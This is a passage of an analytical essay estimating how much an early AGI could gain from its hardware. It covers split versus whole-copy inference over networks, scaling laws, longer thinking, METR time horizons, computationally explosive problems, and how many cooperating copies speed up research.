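Delay was also the main limit in newer experiments. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one laptop at 24.5 tokens per second. Splitting it between two laptops on the same Wi-Fi network lowered the speed to 16.3. Halving the data sent per token did not help. With a simulated delay of 100 ms per hop, the speed fell to 2.8 tokens per second, and guessing ten tokens at a time raised it to 11.3 in a version split into three parts.

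Real connections can be much slower than the distance between machines suggests. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split models between a local machine and a rented one. Two providers had machines in Texas, but one routed all traffic through Virginia. Its round trips took 200 to 400 ms, and the model generated 1.2 tokens per second, compared with 11 to 17 over the other provider's direct connection.

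| Experiment | Parameters | Machines | Tokens per second for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.8 |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | 70 billion | 4 PCs linked through a relay | 1.7, or 5.4 with guessing |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 billion | 3 machines with links slowed to 20 Mbit/s | 2 |
| Cunningham | 12 billion | 2 machines, about 80 ms for a round trip | 8 to 9 |

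Chen and colleagues' system produced 67 tokens per second in total across the 32 copies it was serving at once. None of the larger models reached ten tokens per second for a single copy. The sceptics were right that a large model runs slowly when it is spread over the internet, but the experiments contradict the stronger claim that it can't run at a useful speed. At 1.4 tokens per second, a copy would need one to nine weeks to do a day of human work, if that work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as GPT-5's record on software tasks implies.

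When one machine can hold the whole model, splitting it across several usually slows it down. In *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge* (2026), a token took 104 ms when a small device and a nearby server shared the model, and 41 ms when the server ran all of it.

### Whole copies that exchange text

If every copy runs on its own machine, the copies need to send each other only text. Scher and Thiergart calculated how little data this takes for a group of 128 H100s and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. In ordinary training, the group would have to send and receive 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way. When the group only runs the model, it can read about 40,000 tokens per second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify one of the model's 128,000 possible tokens, so the text amounts to 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than in training.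 Writing is slower and takes only 17 KB/s.

Low-communication training needs less bandwidth than ordinary training, but still far more than text. If such methods made the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, as Scher and Thiergart suppose, training would still need 13.1 MB/s, about 150 times as much as text.

One copy that writes ten tokens per second produces 170 bits per second. A 100 Mbit/s connection could carry the text of more than half a million such copies. Network delay hardly matters, because a copy takes 50 seconds to write a 500-token message and the internet delivers it in a small fraction of a second.

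Copies could also send each other the working memory that a model builds up as it processes text, so the receiver doesn't have to process the same text again. *Coordinated Networking for On-Device Agent-Augmented Real-Time Communication* (2026) puts the size of this memory at 36 KB per token for a model with 3 billion parameters. A text of 8,000 tokens would therefore need 288 MB, compared with about 17 KB for the text itself. Sending the memory over Wi-Fi at around 258 Mbit/s takes about nine seconds. On two small devices that process text slowly, this method cut response times by up to 56 per cent on one and 84 per cent on the other. The example model stores 2.5 MB per token, so its memory for the same text would take 27 minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s. Large models on home connections would do better to send the text and have the receiver process it.

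Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar design in *Parallax*, a system for scattered hardware. It divides each copy among as few machines as possible, keeps those machines in one region, and uses any others to run more copies. They reason that another machine in the chain adds more delay than it saves in computing time, while another complete copy lets the system serve more requests.

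### Which machines can hold a whole model

When each machine runs a whole copy of the system, the main limit is the machine's memory. The table gives measured speeds for the phone and the laptop. The other speeds are upper limits calculated from how fast each machine reads its memory, and the server's figure also includes the delays between its chips.

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
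| iPhone 14 | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters, four-bit | over 12 |
| Intel laptop | Llama, 8 billion parameters, four-bit | 24.5 |
| PC with a 24 GB graphics card | 40 billion parameters, four-bit | 50 |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB (2025) | Example model, 200 billion parameters, eight-bit | 4 |
| Server with eight H100s | Example model | 112 |

A phone can therefore write faster than a person thinks, but only with a model that is weak by current standards. Small machines also have little memory for processing long texts. By Patel and Singh's figures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 0.5 GB to process 4,000 tokens and 17 GB to process 128,000, in addition to the memory for its parameters. A laptop with 16 GB of memory could not handle the longer text.

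The number of consumer cards with at least 24 GB of memory is uncertain. Manufacturers sell very roughly 40 million graphics cards for PCs a year, most of them with less memory. If 5 per cent of the cards from the past five years have 24 GB or more, there are about 10 million of them. Together they would have as much memory as 3 million H100s.

For a model of this size, the most useful hardware outside the AGI's own cluster is in other data centres, not in people's homes. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 4.5 million of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The remaining H100 equivalents would fill roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million eight-chip servers, each able to hold the whole example model and run it at more than ten times human speed.

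Scattered hardware therefore favours many separate minds that exchange messages over one large mind. One participant in the forum debate argued this, pointing out that human organizations work well even though people can exchange only a few words per second. Copies of an AGI could also send each other text much faster than people can speak. Even if the network can connect many copies, how much they could achieve depends on how well they cooperate.

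### What would change this

The size of the first AGI matters most. If a human-level system fitted into 40 billion four-bit parameters, each 24 GB card could run a copy at up to five times human speed, and the roughly 10 million cards could run as many copies. The model size needed to reach a given test score is falling rapidly, which makes this more plausible for later versions than for the first.

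A much larger AGI could run at a useful speed only on large clusters. With 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, it would need about 500 consumer cards, and the delays between them alone would add about 25 seconds per token. Even on eight-H100 servers in different cities, it would need at least 16 servers and take more than a second per token.

Sparse models reduce the time spent reading parameters but not the network delays. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the ten cards would read them in 0.02 seconds instead of 0.2, but would still take half a second to send results to one another. The Mac Studio would gain much more, because it holds the whole model and is limited only by how fast it reads. Its top speed would rise from 4 to about 40 tokens per second. Scattered hardware would therefore be considerably more useful to a sparse AGI if more home computers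 had large memories, even slow ones.

Machines that are close together can also work as a single system. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that a system which must respond within 40 ms cannot use machines outside its own metropolitan area, however much bandwidth connects them. Within one building, a wired network can cut the delay to well under a millisecond. If ten cards could exchange results in 0.1 ms, the example model, with every layer split among them, would take about 60 ms per token instead of 20 seconds, or about 16 tokens per second.

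## What a larger model or longer thinking buys

Extra chips help an AGI only if it can use the added computing to do better work. AI Impacts considers a program that performs as well as a person on hardware that costs as much as a person. If doubling the hardware more than doubles performance, the owner gets better value by buying more, and a system 64 times as expensive might be almost incomparably better at thinking. If performance rises more slowly than hardware, each extra chip adds less, and the first human-level system may stay near human level until its software improves.

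Steep returns could also make AI as cost-effective as human workers earlier. A machine that costs as much as a thousand people might do the work of a thousand people before anyone can run one human-level mind for the price of one person. With a large hardware overhang, the owner could instead scale up the first human-level program immediately.

Whether the returns to more hardware are steep depends on how they are measured. AI Impacts imagines that each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Measured in IQ, the returns are then only logarithmic, since 64 times the hardware adds 120 points. But a mind 20 points above the smartest human might answer scientific questions that thousands of researchers have failed to answer, so the returns in discoveries could be enormous. A commenter suggested that it takes 30 IQ points to double the speed of learning. On that assumption, doubling the hardware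 would make learning only 1.6 times as fast.

Neither number is based on evidence. IQ is also a poor scale for machines, because it ranks people against one another. A score of about 195 already corresponds to the highest scorer among 8 billion people.

### Larger training runs

Developers track a language model's training by its loss. For each token of a test text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. If C is the computing used for training, the loss falls roughly as

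loss = E + A/C^α

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the reducible loss. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to a series of training runs.

With α = 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. The exponent comes from a 2020 OpenAI study, which left out E and fitted the whole loss. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the computing required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, a rate that computer scientists would rarely call tractable.

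DeepMind's 2022 study *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the source of the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, did include E. Ord thinks its results look even worse, because the loss curve flattens as computing increases. But the flattening comes from E, which would limit a perfect predictor too. The reducible part fell faster than in OpenAI's fit. The study found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and with the best division of computing between the two, the combined exponent is

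α = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

Ten times the computing then cuts the reducible loss by 30 per cent, and halving it takes about 90 times.

The running example's cluster can train the example model on 4 trillion tokens in 33 hours. In 100 days it could do about 73 times as much computing, close to the 70-fold increase that Ord gives both from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Using it all to train one model would lower the reducible loss by nearly half if α is 0.15, or by a fifth if it is 0.05. That model would have 1.7 trillion parameters and generate text about a third as fast as the example model, and the cluster could run an eighth as many copies of it.

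If an AGI took 100 days to train on the cluster, a training run with ten times as much computing would take nearly three years on the same chips. Training a larger model is therefore a slow way to use the initial hardware, unless the developer used only a small part of it for the first training run or the AGI finds better training methods.

### Why small changes in loss matter

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict, since even a weak model can complete a common phrase. A model that learns to follow a difficult proof improves mainly on the few tokens where the argument takes a new turn, so its average loss barely falls.

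Small errors also add up over a long task. If a task has n steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a system completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. With 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the error rate per step is ε, the system can complete a task of about 0.69/ε steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better.

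OpenAI's figures show that a model's abilities can change a lot while its loss falls only a little. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company's loss on private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. OpenAI had also taught its models to reason at length, so better prediction was not the only cause of the new ability.

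### Longer thinking

An AGI can use more computing on each problem without training a new model. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones compared this with using more computing for training. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each program combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, so Jones could vary the computing used both to train the network and to search during a game.

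In the board game Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of the games over much of the range tested. Ten times the training computing could replace about 15 times the search computing with no loss of playing strength. If the same trade-off held for language models, an AGI could match the benefit of a tenfold larger training run by thinking 15 times as long on each problem. It could do so immediately, but the cluster would have time for only a fifteenth as many problems. Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so the trade-off may be quite different for other work.

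OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering, showed a similar but less favourable pattern. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in test-time compute. Ord considers needing exponentially more compute for steady gains typical of brute force.

On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the early version of o3 gained only 12 percentage points from about 170 times as much computing, but this almost halved its error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. As a power law, the error rate was inversely proportional to computing raised to the power 0.13, which is close to the exponent for reducible loss in DeepMind's study. The puzzles were fairly easy to begin with, though, as Ord told 80,000 Hours that his ten-year-old child could solve one of them.

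METR gave models different budgets and estimated the length of software task, in hours of human work, that each could complete with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord observed that at low budgets this length grows faster than the spending, probably because a model has to read the problem and set up its work before it can achieve anything. Past what Ord calls the sweet spot, the length grows more slowly and eventually stops growing.

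GPT-5 needed a budget of about $13 per hour of human work for 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour for two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. Spending rose about 25-fold and task length 2.7-fold, so length grew as roughly the 0.3 power of spending. METR had only estimated the price of GPT-5's tokens, but an error in the price would leave the ratio between the budgets unchanged. The budgets are upper limits, so the average task cost less. A human engineer, by comparison, costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task.

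The plateau sets a harder limit than the rising cost. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that the spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), saying that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that it might learn to play decently. METR's curves support Walsh's argument for a model that has finished training, since more time eventually stops helping it. Yampolskiy's dog would be learning all that time, which is more like further training.

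Further training can teach a model to make better use of long reasoning, but it may take a lot of compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer chains of thought productive, and that it improves answers of a fixed length less. According to Epoch AI, Ord estimated from limited data that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

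Long reasoning also takes time. At 180 tokens per second, the example model writes a million tokens in an hour and a half, but 100 million would take more than six days, even if most of the cluster were idle.

### The results of 2026

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. An earlier update (METR, 2026) gave a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

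Genewein and colleagues note that steady growth in computing could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in ability. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, or doubles every 3.6 months. Time horizons have recently grown at the same rate, and so in proportion to effective compute, whereas on the older trend they grew roughly as its square root. The match could be a coincidence, and most of this growth would not be available on a fixed cluster. If only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, and time horizons stayed proportional to effective compute, they would double every seven and a half months.

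The longest horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had completion times measured from people doing the work. METR (2026) warns in a separate note on the measure's limits that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate above 98 per cent, and a system that fails less often may fail in ways that take people longer to fix.

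Progress on work that requires judgement has been slower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so success in mathematics or coding may overstate how much additional computing would help a model choose a research direction.

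The gains in mathematics have been very large. Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. His *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models reached 94 per cent by September.

A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The operators would have had no proof if they had stopped after two days, so the last day's computing was worth far more than an equal share of the result. But one success isn't enough to estimate the average return on a day of computing, which also depends on how often similar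 runs fail and whether more days would have helped them.

Benchmarks with a maximum score can make progress look slower than it is. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and concluded that ten times the computing would soon add only one or two percentage points. But any such score must flatten as it approaches 100 per cent. On Shukla's curve, going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the errors and takes only 5.6 times the computing, a much better return than the scaling laws for loss imply.

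### More computing or better methods?

None of the 2026 results isolates the effect of computing power, because developers improved their training methods at the same time. One way to separate the two effects is to compare models that reached a similar loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news page oaoage, lists Kaplan's figures for several models, with scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability.

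| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss. For these models, reinforcement learning and longer thinking together raised scores more than better pretraining did.

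In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured this for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). This suggests that better pretraining accounts for about half of recent progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

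Larger training runs explain only part of that half. According to estimates in Ord's essay for Forethought, training compute grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in compute contributed 56 per cent of the combined twelvefold gain. Larger pretraining runs would therefore account for about a quarter of recent progress. Part of the other three quarters also comes from compute, because reinforcement learning and longer thinking use it too.

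In brains, too, the effects of size are hard to separate from those of design. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives neuron counts of 71 million for a mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. Branwen doubts that a cat is anything like eleven times as clever as a mouse, but notes that the human brain changed the planet despite such diminishing returns. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, more than humans, so the count alone explains little. Branwen attributes many of those neurons to the elephant's huge body. Among people, a 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. If volume varies by about 10 per cent from person to person, a brain 10 per cent larger goes with 3 or 4 more IQ points. Extrapolated to a doubling of volume, that is about 26 points, close to the 20 in AI Impacts' example. But a doubling is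 far outside the human range, and the correlation does not show that size causes the difference in IQ.

### Problems whose costs explode

A stronger objection to large returns is that the computing needed to solve some problems grows much faster than the problems themselves. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes, argued that this makes a sudden rise to superintelligence almost impossible. The table shows how much larger a problem a system can solve with a million times the computing, depending on how the computing needed grows with the problem's size, n.

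| Cost grows as | A million times the computing solves problems |
|---|---|
| n | a million times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| n⁷ | 7 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 units larger |

In the last row, each added unit doubles the computing needed, so a million times more computing (about 2²⁰) would let a system that could handle 100 units handle 120. Naam gives the example of simulating molecules, which is still hard even though computing is trillions of times cheaper than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods scale as n², and some accurate ones scale as n⁷. In Jones's experiments, each increase in the size of the Hex board raised the computing needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

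Chaos limits forecasts in a similar way, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. If halving the error requires a grid twice as fine in all three dimensions and time steps half as long, it takes 2⁴ = 16 times the computing. A million times the computing, or about 16⁵, would then halve the error five times and extend the forecast by ten days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster and the weather stations would also have to supply more precise data.

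Branwen answers that such limits usually apply to finding exact answers in the worst case. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The computation it requires in the worst case is thought to grow extremely fast as cities are added. Researchers have nevertheless found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would gain little from shortening such a route further.

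A system can also change a problem to make it easier. Branwen cites Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow instead of building a robot that sees as well as a person. Similarly, an AGI that could not forecast a chaotic system might be able to keep it within predictable bounds.

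Naam also applied the argument to intelligence. If designing a mind is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Branwen points out that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. Diminishing returns would make each further improvement harder, but they would not make the system worse.

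Yampolskiy adds that diminishing returns need not have an upper limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though every term is smaller than the one before. But unlimited growth can be slow. The first million terms of this sum add up to only about 14.

Some problems stay hard in practice, and cryptographers choose ones that are hard in the typical case as well as the worst. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Even if the example cluster could test a key with every operation, it would need more than 50 billion years to try them all. A million times the computing power would reduce that to about 54,000 years, and adding 20 bits to the key would cancel the gain. Branwen counters that attackers rarely need to try every key, because they can steal one or exploit a mistake in the software that uses it.

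Several of these replies rely on cleverer methods rather than more computing. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field and breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. The critics are therefore largely right that extra chips alone achieve little on problems where the computation needed grows very rapidly with problem size. But they are wrong to conclude that an AGI could not do much better than people on them, because people don't solve the worst cases exactly either.

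Branwen's last reply is that small advantages can decide contests. The best human chess player, Magnus Carlsen, reached a peak rating of 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The standard formula for expected scores gives Komodo

1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A trader, company or army with a small but consistent advantage could likewise win most of what it competed for. This argument applies to competition between people and machines, but not to problems such as curing a disease.

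### When returns would be steeper than linear

Suppose ability rises as C^β, where C is the amount of computing, and the value of the work rises as ability^γ. The value then rises as C^(βγ), so doubling the computing more than doubles the value only if γ is greater than 1/β.

| Measure of ability | β | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the loss, OpenAI's 2020 fit | 0.05 | 20 |
| One divided by o3's error rate on ARC-AGI-1 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
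| One divided by the reducible loss, DeepMind's 2022 fit | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| Length of software task GPT-5 can complete | 0.3 | 3.3 |

For the last row, a task twice as long would have to be worth almost ten times as much. That seems unlikely for routine programming, but it could be true of research if the longer task is a discovery and the shorter one is a small technical step.

Value could rise this steeply where success depends on many abilities at once. Branwen suggests that a scientist's output may be something like motivation times intelligence times creativity, so that a modest improvement in every factor raises the product a lot. If eight such factors each rose as the 0.15 power of computing, their product would rise as the 1.2 power, slightly faster than linearly. Nobody has measured how many independent factors there are, or whether more computing would improve them all.

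Returns are also steep near a threshold. An almost complete proof is of little use, so the computing that completes it is very valuable, but further computing on that problem adds almost nothing. Problems of different difficulty have these jumps at different points, so the average return across many problems follows a smoother curve. Returns also level off in contests. If a player's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the computing, as Jones's results roughly suggest, a player with ten times its opponent's computing already wins about 91 per cent of games, and more computing can raise that only slightly.

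In an example from AI Impacts, each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. The value of the work then grows faster than the hardware only if an extra 20 points more than doubles that value. Ord thinks financial returns might rise this fast even though technical measures of quality improve slowly. That would help explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

On a fixed cluster, giving one copy ten times as much computing means running nine fewer copies. This is worthwhile when one better answer is worth more than ten ordinary ones, as it might be when trying to prove an open conjecture or designing the AGI's successor.

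## What more copies working together buy

The example cluster can run ten million copies at human speed. If none of them is smarter than a person, how useful they are depends on the kind of work. Jobs such as answering letters or checking accounts need no cooperation, so ten million copies can do as much of this work as ten million people. But to prove one theorem or design one successor, the copies must either all attempt the same problem or divide it among themselves.

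### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose one copy solves a problem with probability p. If k copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 10 tries give a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, 100 tries give 63 per cent, and 1,000 tries make success almost certain. Ten million copies trying once each would have a 63 per cent chance of solving a problem that one copy solves once in ten million tries.

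This helps only if somebody can recognize the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also a share e of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p/(p + (1 − p)e)

If the chance that an attempt is right (p) and the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer (e) are both 1 per cent, about half of the accepted answers are right. If p is one in ten million, the same checker accepts about 100,000 wrong answers for every right one. Mathematics suits repeated attempts because a proof checker such as Lean accepts practically no false proofs. No comparable checker exists for business strategies or theories of ageing, so ten million attempts would mostly produce answers that people still had to assess.

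Without a checker, the copies can vote on the answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives average results for 14 combinations of model and test. A single run answered 67.0 per cent of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of five runs answered 74.7 per cent correctly. If each run had independently had a 67 per cent chance on every question, a majority of the five would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, and a large enough vote would almost never have been wrong. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and where the model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

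Even with a checker that recognizes every right answer, more attempts help little on problems the model almost never solves. A success rate of 1 per cent over 100 problems could mean that the model has a 1 per cent chance on each, in which case 100 tries at each would solve about 63 of them. It could also mean that the model always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, in which case 100 tries at each would still solve only one. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, going from 6 attempts to 1,024 only about halved o3's failures. Almost no failures would have remained if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success and o3 had always recognized a right answer.

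### Dividing one project

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster a project gets when several workers share it. If a fraction f of the work must be done in order and N workers can share the rest equally, the speedup is

S = 1/(f + (1 − f)/N)

| Share that must be done in order | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 10 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
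| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 5 per cent of the work must be done in order, 1,000 copies make the project a little under 20 times as fast, and no number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast. For ten million copies to reach half of their ideal speedup, the part that must be done in order can be no more than a ten-millionth of the work, or one day in a project of ten million working days.

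A large human organization may already be close to this ceiling. If so, replacing it with a larger number of copies would gain almost nothing. Faster copies would still help, because they also speed up the steps that must be done in order. If each copy thinks 18 times as fast as a person, as the example model can at its top speed, the whole project could go up to 18 times as fast.

The law applies to a project of fixed size. A group with more workers can take on a larger project, or many at once, so the law limits how soon the group can finish a given project but not its total output.

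*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. If a tenth of the work has to be done in order, five copies could in theory be 3.6 times as fast as one. On the most parallel version, the typical speedup across teams of various sizes was 2.2. Over all versions, the median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance.

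When the copies chose their own subtasks, the median speedup fell to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single copy. Team members edited the same file at the same time, rewrote one another's work and started subtasks before the prerequisites were finished. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage of choosing freely was that fast copies could take over work from slow ones. Teams also used many more tokens. On the most serial projects, teams with assigned subtasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one copy and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

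### Researchers who duplicate one another's work

Economists have a different way to estimate the value of extra researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the usual equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If it is less than 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because several groups pursue the same idea.

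The output of N equal researchers at any moment therefore rises as N^λ. At λ = 0.5, ten million copies produce as much as about 3,200 copies would if none of their effort were wasted. An AGI would usually enter a field where people already work, so the table also shows how much faster progress would be if ten million copies joined 10,000 equally able human researchers.

| λ | Output of ten million copies, relative to one | Speedup of a field with 10,000 researchers |
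|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 180,000 | 180 |
| 1 | 10 million | 1,000 |

The evidence for any particular value of λ is weak. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of what appears to be the same exponent, ranging from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. Several are based on patent counts, which can change with patent law as well as with invention. Erdil and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a value of 0.75 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who had assumed it.

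We can learn little about λ from long-run growth alone. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, dividing technology's growth rate by effort's gives only the ratio λ/β. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 and estimated β at 3.1 for the whole economy. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55 would fit the same steady growth equally well but imply a much smaller immediate gain from ten million new researchers. Erdil and colleagues report that adding data on research effort often does not improve the equation's fit, so researchers cannot statistically rule out a λ of zero.

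These estimates also rest on a history of much smaller changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of research effort from 1930 to 2015 at 4.3 per cent a year, or about 36-fold overall. Adding ten million copies to a field of 10,000 people would increase its effort 1,000-fold, perhaps within weeks. A power law that fits the slow growth might not hold for such a sudden jump. Under an alternative the paper mentions, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, and the ten million copies would speed the field up by only 75 per cent.

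Copies might have a higher λ than people because they would all be equally able. When a field expands, the people who join it may be less able than those already there, which makes the returns to extra researchers look smaller. But copies might have a lower λ because identical copies with the same information might all try the same thing first, while people with different educations and interests tend to have different ideas.

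### Experiments that take their own time

Some of the ordered work in a project is waiting. If a trial must follow patients for two years, it takes two years however many copies study the results. A project's total time is

waiting time + thinking time ÷ speedup

If a five-year project includes two years of waiting for experiments, even instant thinking makes it only two and a half times as fast.

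Copies can shorten the wait by running experiments at the same time. Suppose a project needs six experiments in a row, each with a yes-or-no result that determines the next. A laboratory could prepare for every possible result and run all 63 experiments (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) at once, so the project would take only as long as a single experiment. But each further step roughly doubles the number of experiments, and 20 steps would need about a million, which requires laboratory capacity that an AGI's initial hardware doesn't provide. Experiments must also run in order when a later one needs something physical from an earlier one, such as the offspring of a treated mouse, and the hardware can't shorten that wait.

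Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, by simulating some of them or choosing more informative ones. Ten million copies could analyse every published result in a field before proposing the next test. The reduction would vary greatly between fields. Pure mathematics needs no physical experiments, and AI research mostly needs chips, which the experiments would have to share with the copies.

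### Controlled tests of agent teams

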